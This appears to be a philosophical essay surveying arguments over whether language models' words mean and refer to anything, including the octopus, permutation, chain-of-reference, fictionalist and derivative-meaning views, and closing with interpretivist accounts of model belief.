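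Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted, with entailed sentences more likely to come next rather than less. This is probably because people explain and repeat themselves. In one collection of news articles, nearly 2% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas the theory's concise speakers would produce well under one in 10,000. The predicted direction worked better for sentences whose entailment depended on "and" or "or". So the theory was wrong about how people use language, but the models had still learned something from text about which sentences entail which.

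### The octopus and the swapped names

Bender and Koller are the best-known critics of the idea that text is enough to learn meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine a deep-sea octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on land and listens until it can use their words as they do. It has never encountered the things they talk about. If someone then shows it several objects and asks which one is a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" won't help, and neither will its skill with "palm" or "shell", because it doesn't know what any of these words stand for. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can never learn meaning from form alone. By form they meant the observable marks of language. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that by meaning they meant the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

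They also doubted that such a system could learn to behave as if it understood, a point that Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. That doubt now looks mistaken, given what models can do. The claim about meaning is harder to test, because a system might talk flawlessly about coconuts without its words being about coconuts. Specialists were already divided in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey from that year in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

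Putnam had a different argument, which doesn't depend on anything going wrong in conversation. It works by swapping what words refer to, as a text with three names and one relation can show. Normally "Ann" refers to person a, "Ben" to person b and "Cleo" to person c. If a taught b, b taught c, and no one did any other teaching, then "taught" is true of two pairs, (a, b) and (b, c).

We can now shift each name's referent by one, so that "Ann" refers to b, "Ben" to c and "Cleo" to a. If we shift the pairs in the same way, "taught" is true of (b, c) and (c, a).

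| Sentence | Normal reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ann taught Ben | (a, b): true | (b, c): true |
| Ben taught Cleo | (b, c): true | (c, a): true |
| Cleo taught Ann | (c, a): false | (a, b): false |
| Ann taught Cleo | (a, c): false | (b, a): false |

The same holds for the other five sentences of this form, such as "Ben taught Ann". It would not work if only the names changed, because "Ben taught Cleo" would then say of c that he taught a, which is false. The relation has to change with them. If π is the rule that moves each person along, the new relation R* must satisfy

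R*(π(x), π(y)) if and only if R(x, y)

Simple sentences determine the truth values of longer ones built with "not", "and" and "everyone", so those also stay the same under every reading. There are 3! = 6 readings for three people and 3,628,800 for ten. Adding more true sentences about the same people doesn't eliminate any of these readings, because the same sentences are true under all of them.

In Putnam's example, summarised in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, "cat" applies to cats*, which might be cherries, rather than to cats. Putnam did not believe that reference was so loose; he was arguing against a philosophical view about truth. But his technical point stands. As the philosopher Jody Azzouni notes, fixing which of a set of sentences are true does little by itself to fix what their words refer to.

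The argument applies to people's words as well as to models'. One reply is that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam would treat this as another sentence whose words, including "cause", can have swapped meanings. That seems wrong, because the reply appeals to the causing itself, which happens whether or not anyone writes about it. David Lewis, whose *Putnam's Paradox* argues that Putnam's argument fails, is associated with another reply, that words refer to natural groups where they can. Cats, unlike cats*, are a natural group. This would rule out cherries as the meaning of "cat", but not XYZ as the meaning of "water", because XYZ is as natural a kind of stuff as H₂O. On both replies, something besides the text has to fix what words refer to.

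### Where the replies part ways

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) classifies positions in the debate by the kind of meaning they attribute to models. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics concerns relations between text and the world. He finds that people have defended five of the 16 possible combinations, and he adds a sixth of his own.

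| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Inference only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Structural match | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles the world's | Søgaard's earlier work |
| Chains of communication | Yes | Yes, through the people who wrote the text | Cappelen and Dever, Mandelkern and Linzen |
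| Chatbots only | Yes | Only through learning from human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Mixed | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and outside causes | Søgaard |

Søgaard suspects the first two camps largely agree but use the word "semantics" differently. It would be odd to deny that models have inferential meaning in some sense, because they handle inferences in text they have never seen and are too small to have memorised most of their training data.

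Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus can't find the coconut, but they reject the assumption that meaning consists of reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful and refers to nothing. Everyone knows what a postage stamp is, though nobody has considered every possible stamp, such as one made of clear glass or one larger than a house. What makes something a stamp is roughly that people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Text carries traces of such roles because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements.

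This is a good answer to the claim that models' words mean nothing at all. It is also compatible with the permutation argument, since the words keep their relations to one another under every swap. But it doesn't settle whether a model's statements are true. In the example of the two models trained on laymen's messages, "Arthritis can occur in the thigh" could play the same role in both models and be true in only one. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that is relevant to some concepts and not others, and it seems to be relevant to arthritis.

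### Can structure exclude the rival readings?

The swap worked because "taught" was free to change along with the names. If "taught" has to mean taught, each of the five rivals makes some sentence false. Each person has a unique place in the pattern, since a taught somebody and had no teacher, b had a teacher and taught somebody, and c had a teacher and taught nobody. Perhaps a model's internal structure also has only one good match with the world.

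There is evidence for matches of this kind. Researchers have extracted a bilingual dictionary by aligning the vectors of models for different languages, without giving the program any translations. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, with similar colours close together. They also cite work in which a few examples were enough to match a model's colour words to real colours.

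The standard objection goes back to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. If we may choose any relations, almost any collection with enough members has the required structure. Søgaard replies that we cannot choose the relations freely, because the distance between two vectors has a fixed definition and matches something people can recognise, such as similarity between colours. He also points to studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of databases of facts, so the match does not look like an accident.

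This makes the cherries very unlikely, but structure cannot separate two things that have the same place in the pattern, such as Oscar's water and his double's. Also, in most of the studies, the model's vectors match other representations, such as images, brain measurements or another model's vectors. Søgaard calls this weak referential semantics and claims only that the evidence supports this weak kind. Getting from a picture of a dog to the dog still requires some account of what makes it a picture of that dog.

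### What training and feedback might add

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described that last difficulty in 1990 with the example of learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unknown characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the version for language models, which they call the vector grounding problem. Researchers use "grounding" for at least five things, including links between words and images or between words and databases, but most of these only connect one representation to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the kind that matters is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

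On their account, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, though the link may be long and run through other people. It must also have the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training kept it for doing so. The second condition explains how a state, unlike smoke, can be wrong. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is why hearts still exist, so a heart that doesn't pump is failing at its function.

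Text links a model to the world through the people who wrote it, which meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because a model that only predicts tokens succeeds when it gets the next token right, and that is a fact about text. Feedback can change this. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers purely for accuracy, and that developers then train the model to make the more accurate answer more likely. The internal states that remain after this training remain partly because they help the model get the facts right, so their success now depends on the world.

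One can object that judges reward what they think is accurate, so if they all share a mistake, training favours states that help the model agree with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly point out that a model can be inaccurate and still have states that are about the world, but this doesn't settle whether the function of those states is to track the facts or the judges' opinions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough to fix meaning. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode which player holds each square. When researchers edited those states to switch a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. But most text lacks the strict rules and fixed set of pieces that games have.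 In a later summary of their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may track features of the world that correspond to no human concept.

On this account, two models with identical weights can differ in content because their histories differ. The random file that happens to match a trained model, the counterpart of Swampman, would refer to nothing. If one model reached its weights through pretraining and feedback, and another reached the same weights by luck through pretraining alone, some states would refer in the first but not in the second. Søgaard finds this kind of result absurd. If people uploaded both models to a sharing site and others copied them, some copies would have reference and others would lack it, even though every number was the same. The objection has some force, but it applies equally to any view on which outside causes matter, including Søgaard's own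 mixed position.

### A proof about learning from code

Bender and Koller also asked whether a learner could work out what computer programs do by reading code without running it. Programmers often write checks such as "assert x == 3", which stop the program unless the two sides are equal, and a learner could use these as clues. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues posed this question mathematically. Their learner can ask, about any two expressions in any context, whether they have the same value. It can ask any finite number of these questions, and must then be right in every context.

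The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string that has the same value, which gives "2+2", "3+1" and "4" the same label. The label is arbitrary, so even here the labels show only which expressions have the same value, not what that value is.

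If values can vary with context, the learner can fail. The proof uses a family of simple programs that test whether a number n is smaller than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. If the learner tries 5, 80 and 1,000 and the test comes out true each time, M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. Whenever the learner stops, some finite M fits all the answers so far but would make the test false for a larger n.

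A human programmer who had to discover M from the same checks would fail too, so the theorem doesn't show that people have an ability that text-trained models lack. The theorem also allows no errors, a very high standard that nobody applies to human speakers. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs in a modest number of questions. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code. They have shown that unlimited text of a certain kind can leave a meaning undetermined even for a perfect learner.

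### Which words text handles well

Patterns in text fix the meanings of logical words best. Coelho Mollo and Millière think inference is not enough for other words, but they allow that it may be all there is to the meaning of "and" and "or", and a model can learn the relevant inferences from text. These words also kept their meaning through every swap of Ann, Ben and Cleo. Text can probably fix the meanings of number words almost as well, since what matters about "seven" is mostly its place among the other numbers.

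Patterns in text are also fairly good at fixing the meanings of words for social arrangements, such as "stamp", "treaty" and "contract". A treaty still exists if someone burns the paper it is written on, and text is a good source on what a treaty commits people to. But a stamp's role involves letters and payments, so text can fix the meaning of "stamp" only as well as it fixes the meanings of "letter" and "payment".

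For colours, text can supply most of the pattern, and a few examples can supply the rest. For words such as "here" and "that", text can supply the general rule but often not what the word refers to in a particular message. A model can learn from text that "here" is wherever the speaker is, but a message often doesn't reveal where its writer was standing.

Text has more trouble fixing the meanings of natural kind terms, because more than one possible substance can match everything people write about "water", as H₂O and Putnam's imaginary XYZ both did in 1750. Modern text adds that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, but this helps only if it is already settled what "hydrogen" and "oxygen" refer to.

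Patterns in text are probably least able to fix the meanings of names of people and places. Text can separate two people called Paul Martin if one plays hockey and the other was prime minister of Canada, just as it separates the two uses of "crane". But the person who best fits the text need not be the one the name refers to, as in Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt. Søgaard similarly explains the meaning of colour words by internal structure and the reference of names by the chains of speakers who pass them on.

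## Whether a model's words inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text

According to Kripke, someone who has only overheard the name "Feynman" can still use it to refer to Feynman. Several philosophers think language models refer in much the same way. On this view, a model's words refer because they already referred when people wrote them in the training text, so their reference depends on where the text came from as well as on its wording.

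### Luke's message and the ants' trail

Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe two copies of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". One is a pattern that ants at a picnic happen to make as they walk. The other is a text message from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false, because Gödel found the proof. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only real belief about the man fits Gödel.

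The argument for models can be set out in steps:

1. A word refers because of its history in a community of speakers, not because of what its user knows, has experienced or can recognise.
2. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind.
3. A model that learns a word from that text and goes on to produce it continues the word's history, as Luke does.
4. So the word in the model's output refers to whatever the writers used it to refer to.

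The Luke case supports the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen borrow a reply from Kripke to the objection that Luke at least knows something trivial, such as that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Suppose both logicians went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and got their present names later. Luke would then not know even that, but he would still be referring to Peano.

The second premise answers the worry that models receive only marks, because the marks in a training corpus have histories whether or not the model has access to them. Luke has no access to the history of his word either. If asked, he would trace it to the man who proved incompleteness.

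Mandelkern and Linzen offer evidence for the third premise but do not claim to have proved it. Their main evidence is that models converse with people in fairly ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send sensible messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy had joined our speech community and was referring to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human and wants to get out, so the case doesn't show that a model has everything Izzy has.

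Their conclusion is about whether a model's words refer, which is a separate question from whether the model itself is talking about anything. The names in a photocopied letter refer to people, even though the photocopier isn't talking about anyone. Similarly, a model's "Peano" could refer to Peano even if the model had no beliefs about him.

### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

*Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) challenges the first premise. History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there has never been any XYZ here. But wherever people have used the word around H₂O, there has also been oxygen, so the same explanation can't tell us why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen.

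Ostertag relies on the theory that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a difference between them. Suppose John gets paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis can get, while José and Maryan do not. If only John had untreated syphilis, that explains why he got paresis and they didn't, even though nine in ten people with untreated syphilis never get it. Similarly, the presence of H₂O in a word's history explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, which is not in that history. It doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen is in the history too.

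He considers a repair in which ordinary speakers defer to experts, namely chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, and even at work they mean different things by the word. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, but one whose measurements are sensitive to isotopes (heavier and lighter versions of an element) may not. Speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do that without the beliefs and intentions that the first premise was supposed to make unnecessary.

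The gap is real, and it affects names too. Peano's head was present at every event that involved Peano, yet "Peano" doesn't name his head. But this problem concerns how a word first gets its reference, which the interests and intentions of the people who wrote the training text could settle. By the time anyone trains a model, "water" already refers to H₂O, and the model only has to inherit that reference. The first premise should therefore be the weaker claim that history passes on a reference that people's intentions helped to fix.

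Ostertag also answers this version by pointing out that, for Kripke, each speaker in the chain must intend to keep the reference. He accepts that models' outputs could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that reference may require some intention, but they think it must be a lightweight one, since small children use names successfully without being able to explain what a speech community is. They leave open whether models have even this kind of intention.

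### Names, "democracy" and "here"

Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are all proper names or words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "elm". "Democracy" and "mathematics" also have histories of use, but those histories don't lead back to an object that somebody once pointed at. "Here" and "now" depend on the speaker's place and time, and it is unclear where a language model is, or who "us" would be when it uses the word.

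The argument covers more words than Baggio and Murphy allow, though not all words. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) extends it to paradigm terms, which apply to anything of the same type as certain examples. These include words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball). "Here" is still an exception, because a model has no location to inherit.

Baggio and Murphy also object that models process tokens, not words. The software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" hardly has a history of referring to anything. This objection is weaker, because the argument requires only that the word in the output comes from earlier uses of the word, however it is processed in between. A photocopier works with dots, which have no history of referring to anything either, and the copy still contains words.

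Their deeper objection is that words never refer to anything, because only people do. They recognize that if "Peano" in a model's output is not connected to Peano, it is hard to say that the model's biography of him contains errors. They answer that a model's text can be about electrons, for example, even if neither the model nor its words refer to electrons. This may be enough for fact-checking, but something still has to make the text about electrons rather than some other particle that would fit the same sentences, and the history of the word "electron" is an obvious candidate.

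They also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. Even if it became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, they say, it would obviously have no philosophical significance. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the trails have no history of referential use and so the second premise fails. The case even suits their view. If the trails matched Wikipedia letter for letter, training on each in the same way would produce two models with identical weights, but only the one trained on human writing would refer to Peano. An internalist would have to say that either both models refer to him or neither does.

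### How a model might join the chain

Koch defends the third premise while assuming that models have no mental states at all. He separates picking up a name from using it afterwards. People mostly use names automatically, without thinking of deferring to anyone, so for later uses it is enough that the speaker does not decide to use the name differently. When the speaker picks up the name, though, something has to tie their future use to other people's. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in models, because it adjusts the model until it uses words as the writers did. Kripke wanted to exclude cases like the aardvark called Napoleon, and a system built to follow existing use doesn't produce them. Koch admits that developers could build a system that deviates from human use, so the link depends on how they train it.

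On Koch's account, the writers' use of a word has already fixed its referent, and training only has to continue that use. Similarly, when a scribe copies a letter in a language he can't read, the words in his copy still refer to what the letter's writer used them to refer to. One can object that training preserves only the pattern of words, and that the two-planets case showed that one pattern can fit different referents. The objection can be met with this reply, since Koch's account doesn't rely on the pattern to select a referent.

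The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's account, arguing that training does not treat documents as sentences. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. Kant and A. J. Ayer meant something by what they wrote, but that makes no difference to the count. The essay supports this partly with ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence. The comparison also goes too far, because a count keeps only one number, whereas a model keeps enough information about how people use "Einstein" to produce new and mostly correct sentences with the name.

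The essay itself suggests that the designers' intentions supply the reference. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and both receive automated messages from their bank. No employee is thinking of either man when a message goes out, yet "Samuel" in each message refers to only one of them, because that man wrote his name on a form and the bank set up its system to contact its customers. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, though it has no intentions. ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, so the names in its answers refer. An accidental duplicate of ChatGPT that nobody had designed or trained would not be stating truths.

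The bank example is convincing because the bank has a record that connects each message to a customer. A model's designers have no such record for most of the names in the corpus, many of which they have never heard. At most, they can intend the model to use each name as the writers did, and then the writers' use determines whom the name refers to. The proposal also has an odd consequence. Suppose a team trains a model only to measure how predictable English is, then decides a year later to release it as a chatbot. If the designers' intentions supply the reference, the model's names start to refer on the day of that decision, although the weights and the training text have not changed. On Koch's account, the names referred all along, which seems more natural.

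Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies two theories of language to the question. Most work on the question instead examines whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for having thoughts, which Grindrod thinks is the wrong test for words.

The first comes from Gareth Evans's later work. Evans held that a name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers deal directly with the bearer and can add to this information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and consumers refer just as fully as producers do. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of all the names they use. Grindrod cites tests in which a model has to label the names in a sentence as evidence that models have absorbed the necessary information.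 In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, the model should label "Barbara" as a person, "UK" as a location and "NHS" as an organisation.

This description explains why critics feel that something is missing, without implying that the output is meaningless. Models depend on other people's contact with the world, as anyone who talks about Aristotle does. The description less clearly fits a model with a camera, which might learn to recognise somebody and add to what others know about her. Evans's original account required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which of several people with the same name the speaker meant. Grindrod's version drops this requirement and suggests that the rest of the conversation could settle who is meant.

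According to the second theory, Ruth Millikan's, people keep copying a word because it does something useful for both speaker and hearer, and this is the word's function. Each new copy inherits the function from earlier copies, whatever the speaker is thinking. The ants' trail has no function because it is not a copy of anything, but the words in a model's output do descend from earlier uses. Grindrod adds that the word's function must help to explain why the word appears. This condition is meant to include large models and exclude a crude program that chooses each word only by looking at the word before. The two are hard to separate this way, since the crude program also outputs "Peano" only because people found the name useful and kept writing it. It may be better to accept that single words refer even in the crude program's output.

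### The case that the output means nothing

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue against this view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their premises are that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example uses an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in the window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If that is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though everything else in the situation favoured the other reading.

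They then extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could have countless meanings in different possible languages, and something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear in Canada and about a car in Britain, depending on what the speaker is trying to say. The intentions they require are modest. A speaker needs internal concepts that correspond to the meanings of her words and explain what she says, but she doesn't have to be able to describe any of this.

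The argument applies even to words like "and", whose meanings seemed easiest to learn from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can draw the right inferences with "and" without meaning "and" by it, since an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. In their view, the pattern amounts to the word "and" only if it joins propositions, and they think a model's output contains none.

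Deference might replace intentions in passing on reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen the view that someone gives a word its usual meaning just by acquiring it from a community that uses it that way. The owner of the aardvark is a counterexample, since he also got the name from other people but intended to use it differently. His case shows that a contrary intention can break the chain, but not that every link needs a supporting intention. Koch's proposal is meant to fill this gap.

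They also ask what happens when many people share a name. If a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information on "Muhammad", then a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would seem to be about the boxer. The emails to the two Samuels suggest that the message is about the customer, because his name reaches the model through his own records during the conversation. Koch allows that a model can pick up a name's reference from a chat and keep it for the rest of that chat.

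The second premise is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment, so its internal states can't distinguish the two, but this is true only of the vector the model starts with. As Grindrod explains, each layer of the network then adjusts the vector to fit the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. A model can thus have distinct internal states for the two meanings of "bat", and these can affect what it writes next. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye's modest account requires, though it doesn't prove that the model has an intention.

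They still have to explain why the output seems meaningful and why people learn from it. They answer that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, as someone might for an ant trail that looked like an English sentence. On this view, readers choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something.

### Chatbots as make-believe

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) develops a similar idea in more detail. Mallory finds that a chatbot's output has no meaning under several common theories of meaning. The bot does not intentionally repeat other people's words, does not intend to communicate, and does not follow conventions in the sense that requires being able to choose otherwise. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

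Mallory proposes that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. On this view, people who use a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe in which the bot is a speaker and its text is a prop. Such games can teach people about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, took it as a sign of delusion when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory thinks she was also playing make-believe.

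This is plausible for ELIZA's users, but less so for an engineer who asks a model why a program crashes and changes the code based on the answer, since the engineer does not seem to be pretending. Mallory applied the theory only to the chatbots that existed in 2023 and accepted that later systems might not need it.

According to fictionalism, readers supply the meaning, so the relevant practice is theirs and not that of the people who wrote the training text. If someone swapped the models' storage drives between Earth and Twin Earth, "water" in the output of the model now on Earth would presumably be about H₂O as soon as people there started reading it. Fictionalism also implies that a chatbot cannot literally lie, because its words mean nothing, although it can play a liar in the fiction.

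### Copies, new sentences and new names

A middle position is that a model's words have meaning the way a photocopy's do. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) distinguishes basic meaning from derivative meaning. Words have basic meaning when an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions produces them directly, and derivative meaning when they get their meaning from words with basic meaning. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make it.

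Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopied words keep their reference, because photocopying leaves the text unchanged. But language models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach these new sentences by first considering simpler programs. The simplest copies single words at random from human writing. Each "Shakespeare" it outputs refers to Shakespeare, because it is a copy. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only chance has put the words together.

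A second program replaces the name in a sentence that somebody wrote with another name, which may give "Plato was born in 1564". Possibly nobody has ever written this sentence, but it is meaningful and false. The program takes the name from one place and the sentence structure from another, and reliably preserves both. Preserving grammar is not always enough, because some grammatical strings are nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that a model has to preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the string according to the conventions of English.

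Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English ones, training would produce the same weights and the same outputs, so the model must be responding to the statistics and not to what anyone could understand. They are right that the weights would be the same. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks from a page in that language as from the matching English page, and each copy would mean what its original meant, so a process can preserve meaning without being sensitive to it. It is uncertain how much a process can rearrange a text before the meaning is lost. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that someone could copy a book by hand so carelessly that its original sense disappears. Ordinary sentences about well-known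 people and things seem well within the limit.

New names are a harder problem for derivative meaning. Suppose an astronomer gives a model the measurements of several unnamed craters and asks it to suggest names. The model calls one "Ossian's Thumb" and then writes that Ossian's Thumb is deeper than its neighbours. This looks like a true or false statement about a particular crater, but no earlier text used the name for it, so the name has no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. Novel reference would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own, and some theories of what it takes to have these imply that models do have them.

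Koch suggests a less dramatic explanation, based on Kripke's view that people can introduce a name by description, without pointing at anything. A model can write that "Ossian's Thumb" is the name of the crater at certain coordinates, and people can adopt the name on those terms. The words in the description have inherited their reference, and they determine what the new name refers to. This explanation works well for the crater, because the astronomer can make the description official.

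This account works less well where no person is involved. Several copies of a model may work together on a long programming job, and one may coin a name for a fault that the others then use to find and repair it. If the name refers, then either the first copy stipulated what it refers to, which sounds like an intention, or a name can come to refer without anyone intending it to. If the name does not refer, then it guided every repair while referring to nothing, and only gained a reference when an engineer read the log. Both answers are uncomfortable, but the second seems worse.

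### When models wrote the training text

Developers already train models partly on text that other models wrote, as the Olmo 3 team did in post-training. If a new model learned only from the output of an older model that had learned from people, would the new model's word "Peano" still refer to Peano?

If models have derivative meaning, a model trained on another model's output probably has it too. A photocopy of a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. The model's words need a suitable causal connection to words that a person wrote, and there is no obvious limit on the number of steps. Koch's account implies the same, as long as each round of training continues the existing use of the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would disagree. They point out that a photograph of an ant trail has no more meaning than the trail, so if the older model's output means nothing,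 the newer model has no meaning to inherit. On their view, a corpus that mixed human and machine writing would contain meaningful and meaningless uses of the same word, and a reader might not be able to tell them apart from the wording.

A naming practice can outlive its producers, the people who knew the bearer, as "Aristotle" shows, so a name can still refer to its original bearer in a corpus written entirely by consumers. But nobody left in the practice can check the information against the person. Suppose the older model confuses two chemists with the same surname and credits the first with most of the second's work, and the newer model learns from thousands of documents with this mistake. If reference follows the original chain, the documents contain false statements about the first chemist. If it follows the dominant source of the information, as in Evans's case of the hermit called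 Turnip, the name may have come to refer to the second. Grindrod concedes that consumers with enough influence can change a practice, and gives the example of an ancient historian who spreads a falsehood about Aristotle. A model that writes a large part of a corpus could have that kind of influence.

When a model makes up a person, no chain of use connects the name to anyone real. Suppose a model invents a botanist called Edda Marrow, along with her birthplace and discoveries, and developers train a second model on a thousand documents about her. The history of the name leads back only to the invention. Even if a real botanist had the same name and career, the documents would not be about her, because nothing connects them to her. Now suppose people had written the same thousand documents, word for word, about a real Edda Marrow. Training would produce the same weights. If reference depends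 on history, the name refers to a woman only in the second case. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by examining the model, but the developers could if they had recorded who or what wrote each document.

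## What it takes to attribute a belief to a model, and where the training text enters

Even if a model's words get their reference from the people who wrote its training text, it doesn't follow that the model believes anything. A theory of belief has to explain both what makes a system a believer and what makes its belief about, say, kidneys rather than livers. The training text could matter to either, and the main theories differ considerably on its role.

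### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretivists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief is part of the best explanation of its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Desire is likewise defined in terms of belief, so an interpreter has to attribute both at once. Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix a failing test. The agent opens a file, changes the line that converts time zones and runs the test again. These actions make sense if the agent wants the test to pass and believes that the fault is in that line. If it had believed that the test was wrong, it would have changed the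 test instead.

Interpretivists disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter uses only behaviour, with David Lewis, whose interpreter uses all the physical facts about a person, including what goes on inside their head. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" belongs with Davidson's approach. For a neural network, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, including weights, activations, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about the environment.

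Where the corpus enters depends on which of these facts count. If only behaviour counts, the corpus is just a cause, because two models with the same weights respond alike to every prompt, and the same explanation fits the behaviour of both. If the surroundings count too, content depends on something outside the model, but not necessarily on the corpus. If a plumber on Earth fixed a leak with help from the model trained on Twin Earth, an interpreter watching them would naturally credit the model with beliefs about H₂O, although the people who wrote its training text had never encountered any. The corpus is part of what makes the belief what it is only if the model's history counts as well. Davidson evidently thought that history counted, since he denied that Swampman had any thoughts.

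Models also may not behave in an organised enough way for any of this to apply. One reason for doubt is that they only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots, and that a person who did nothing but type could still have beliefs and desires. They cite an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously been the player receiving the offer. Coding agents are better evidence, since they make plans, test the results and change the plan when it fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and they often start a session with no memory of the last one.

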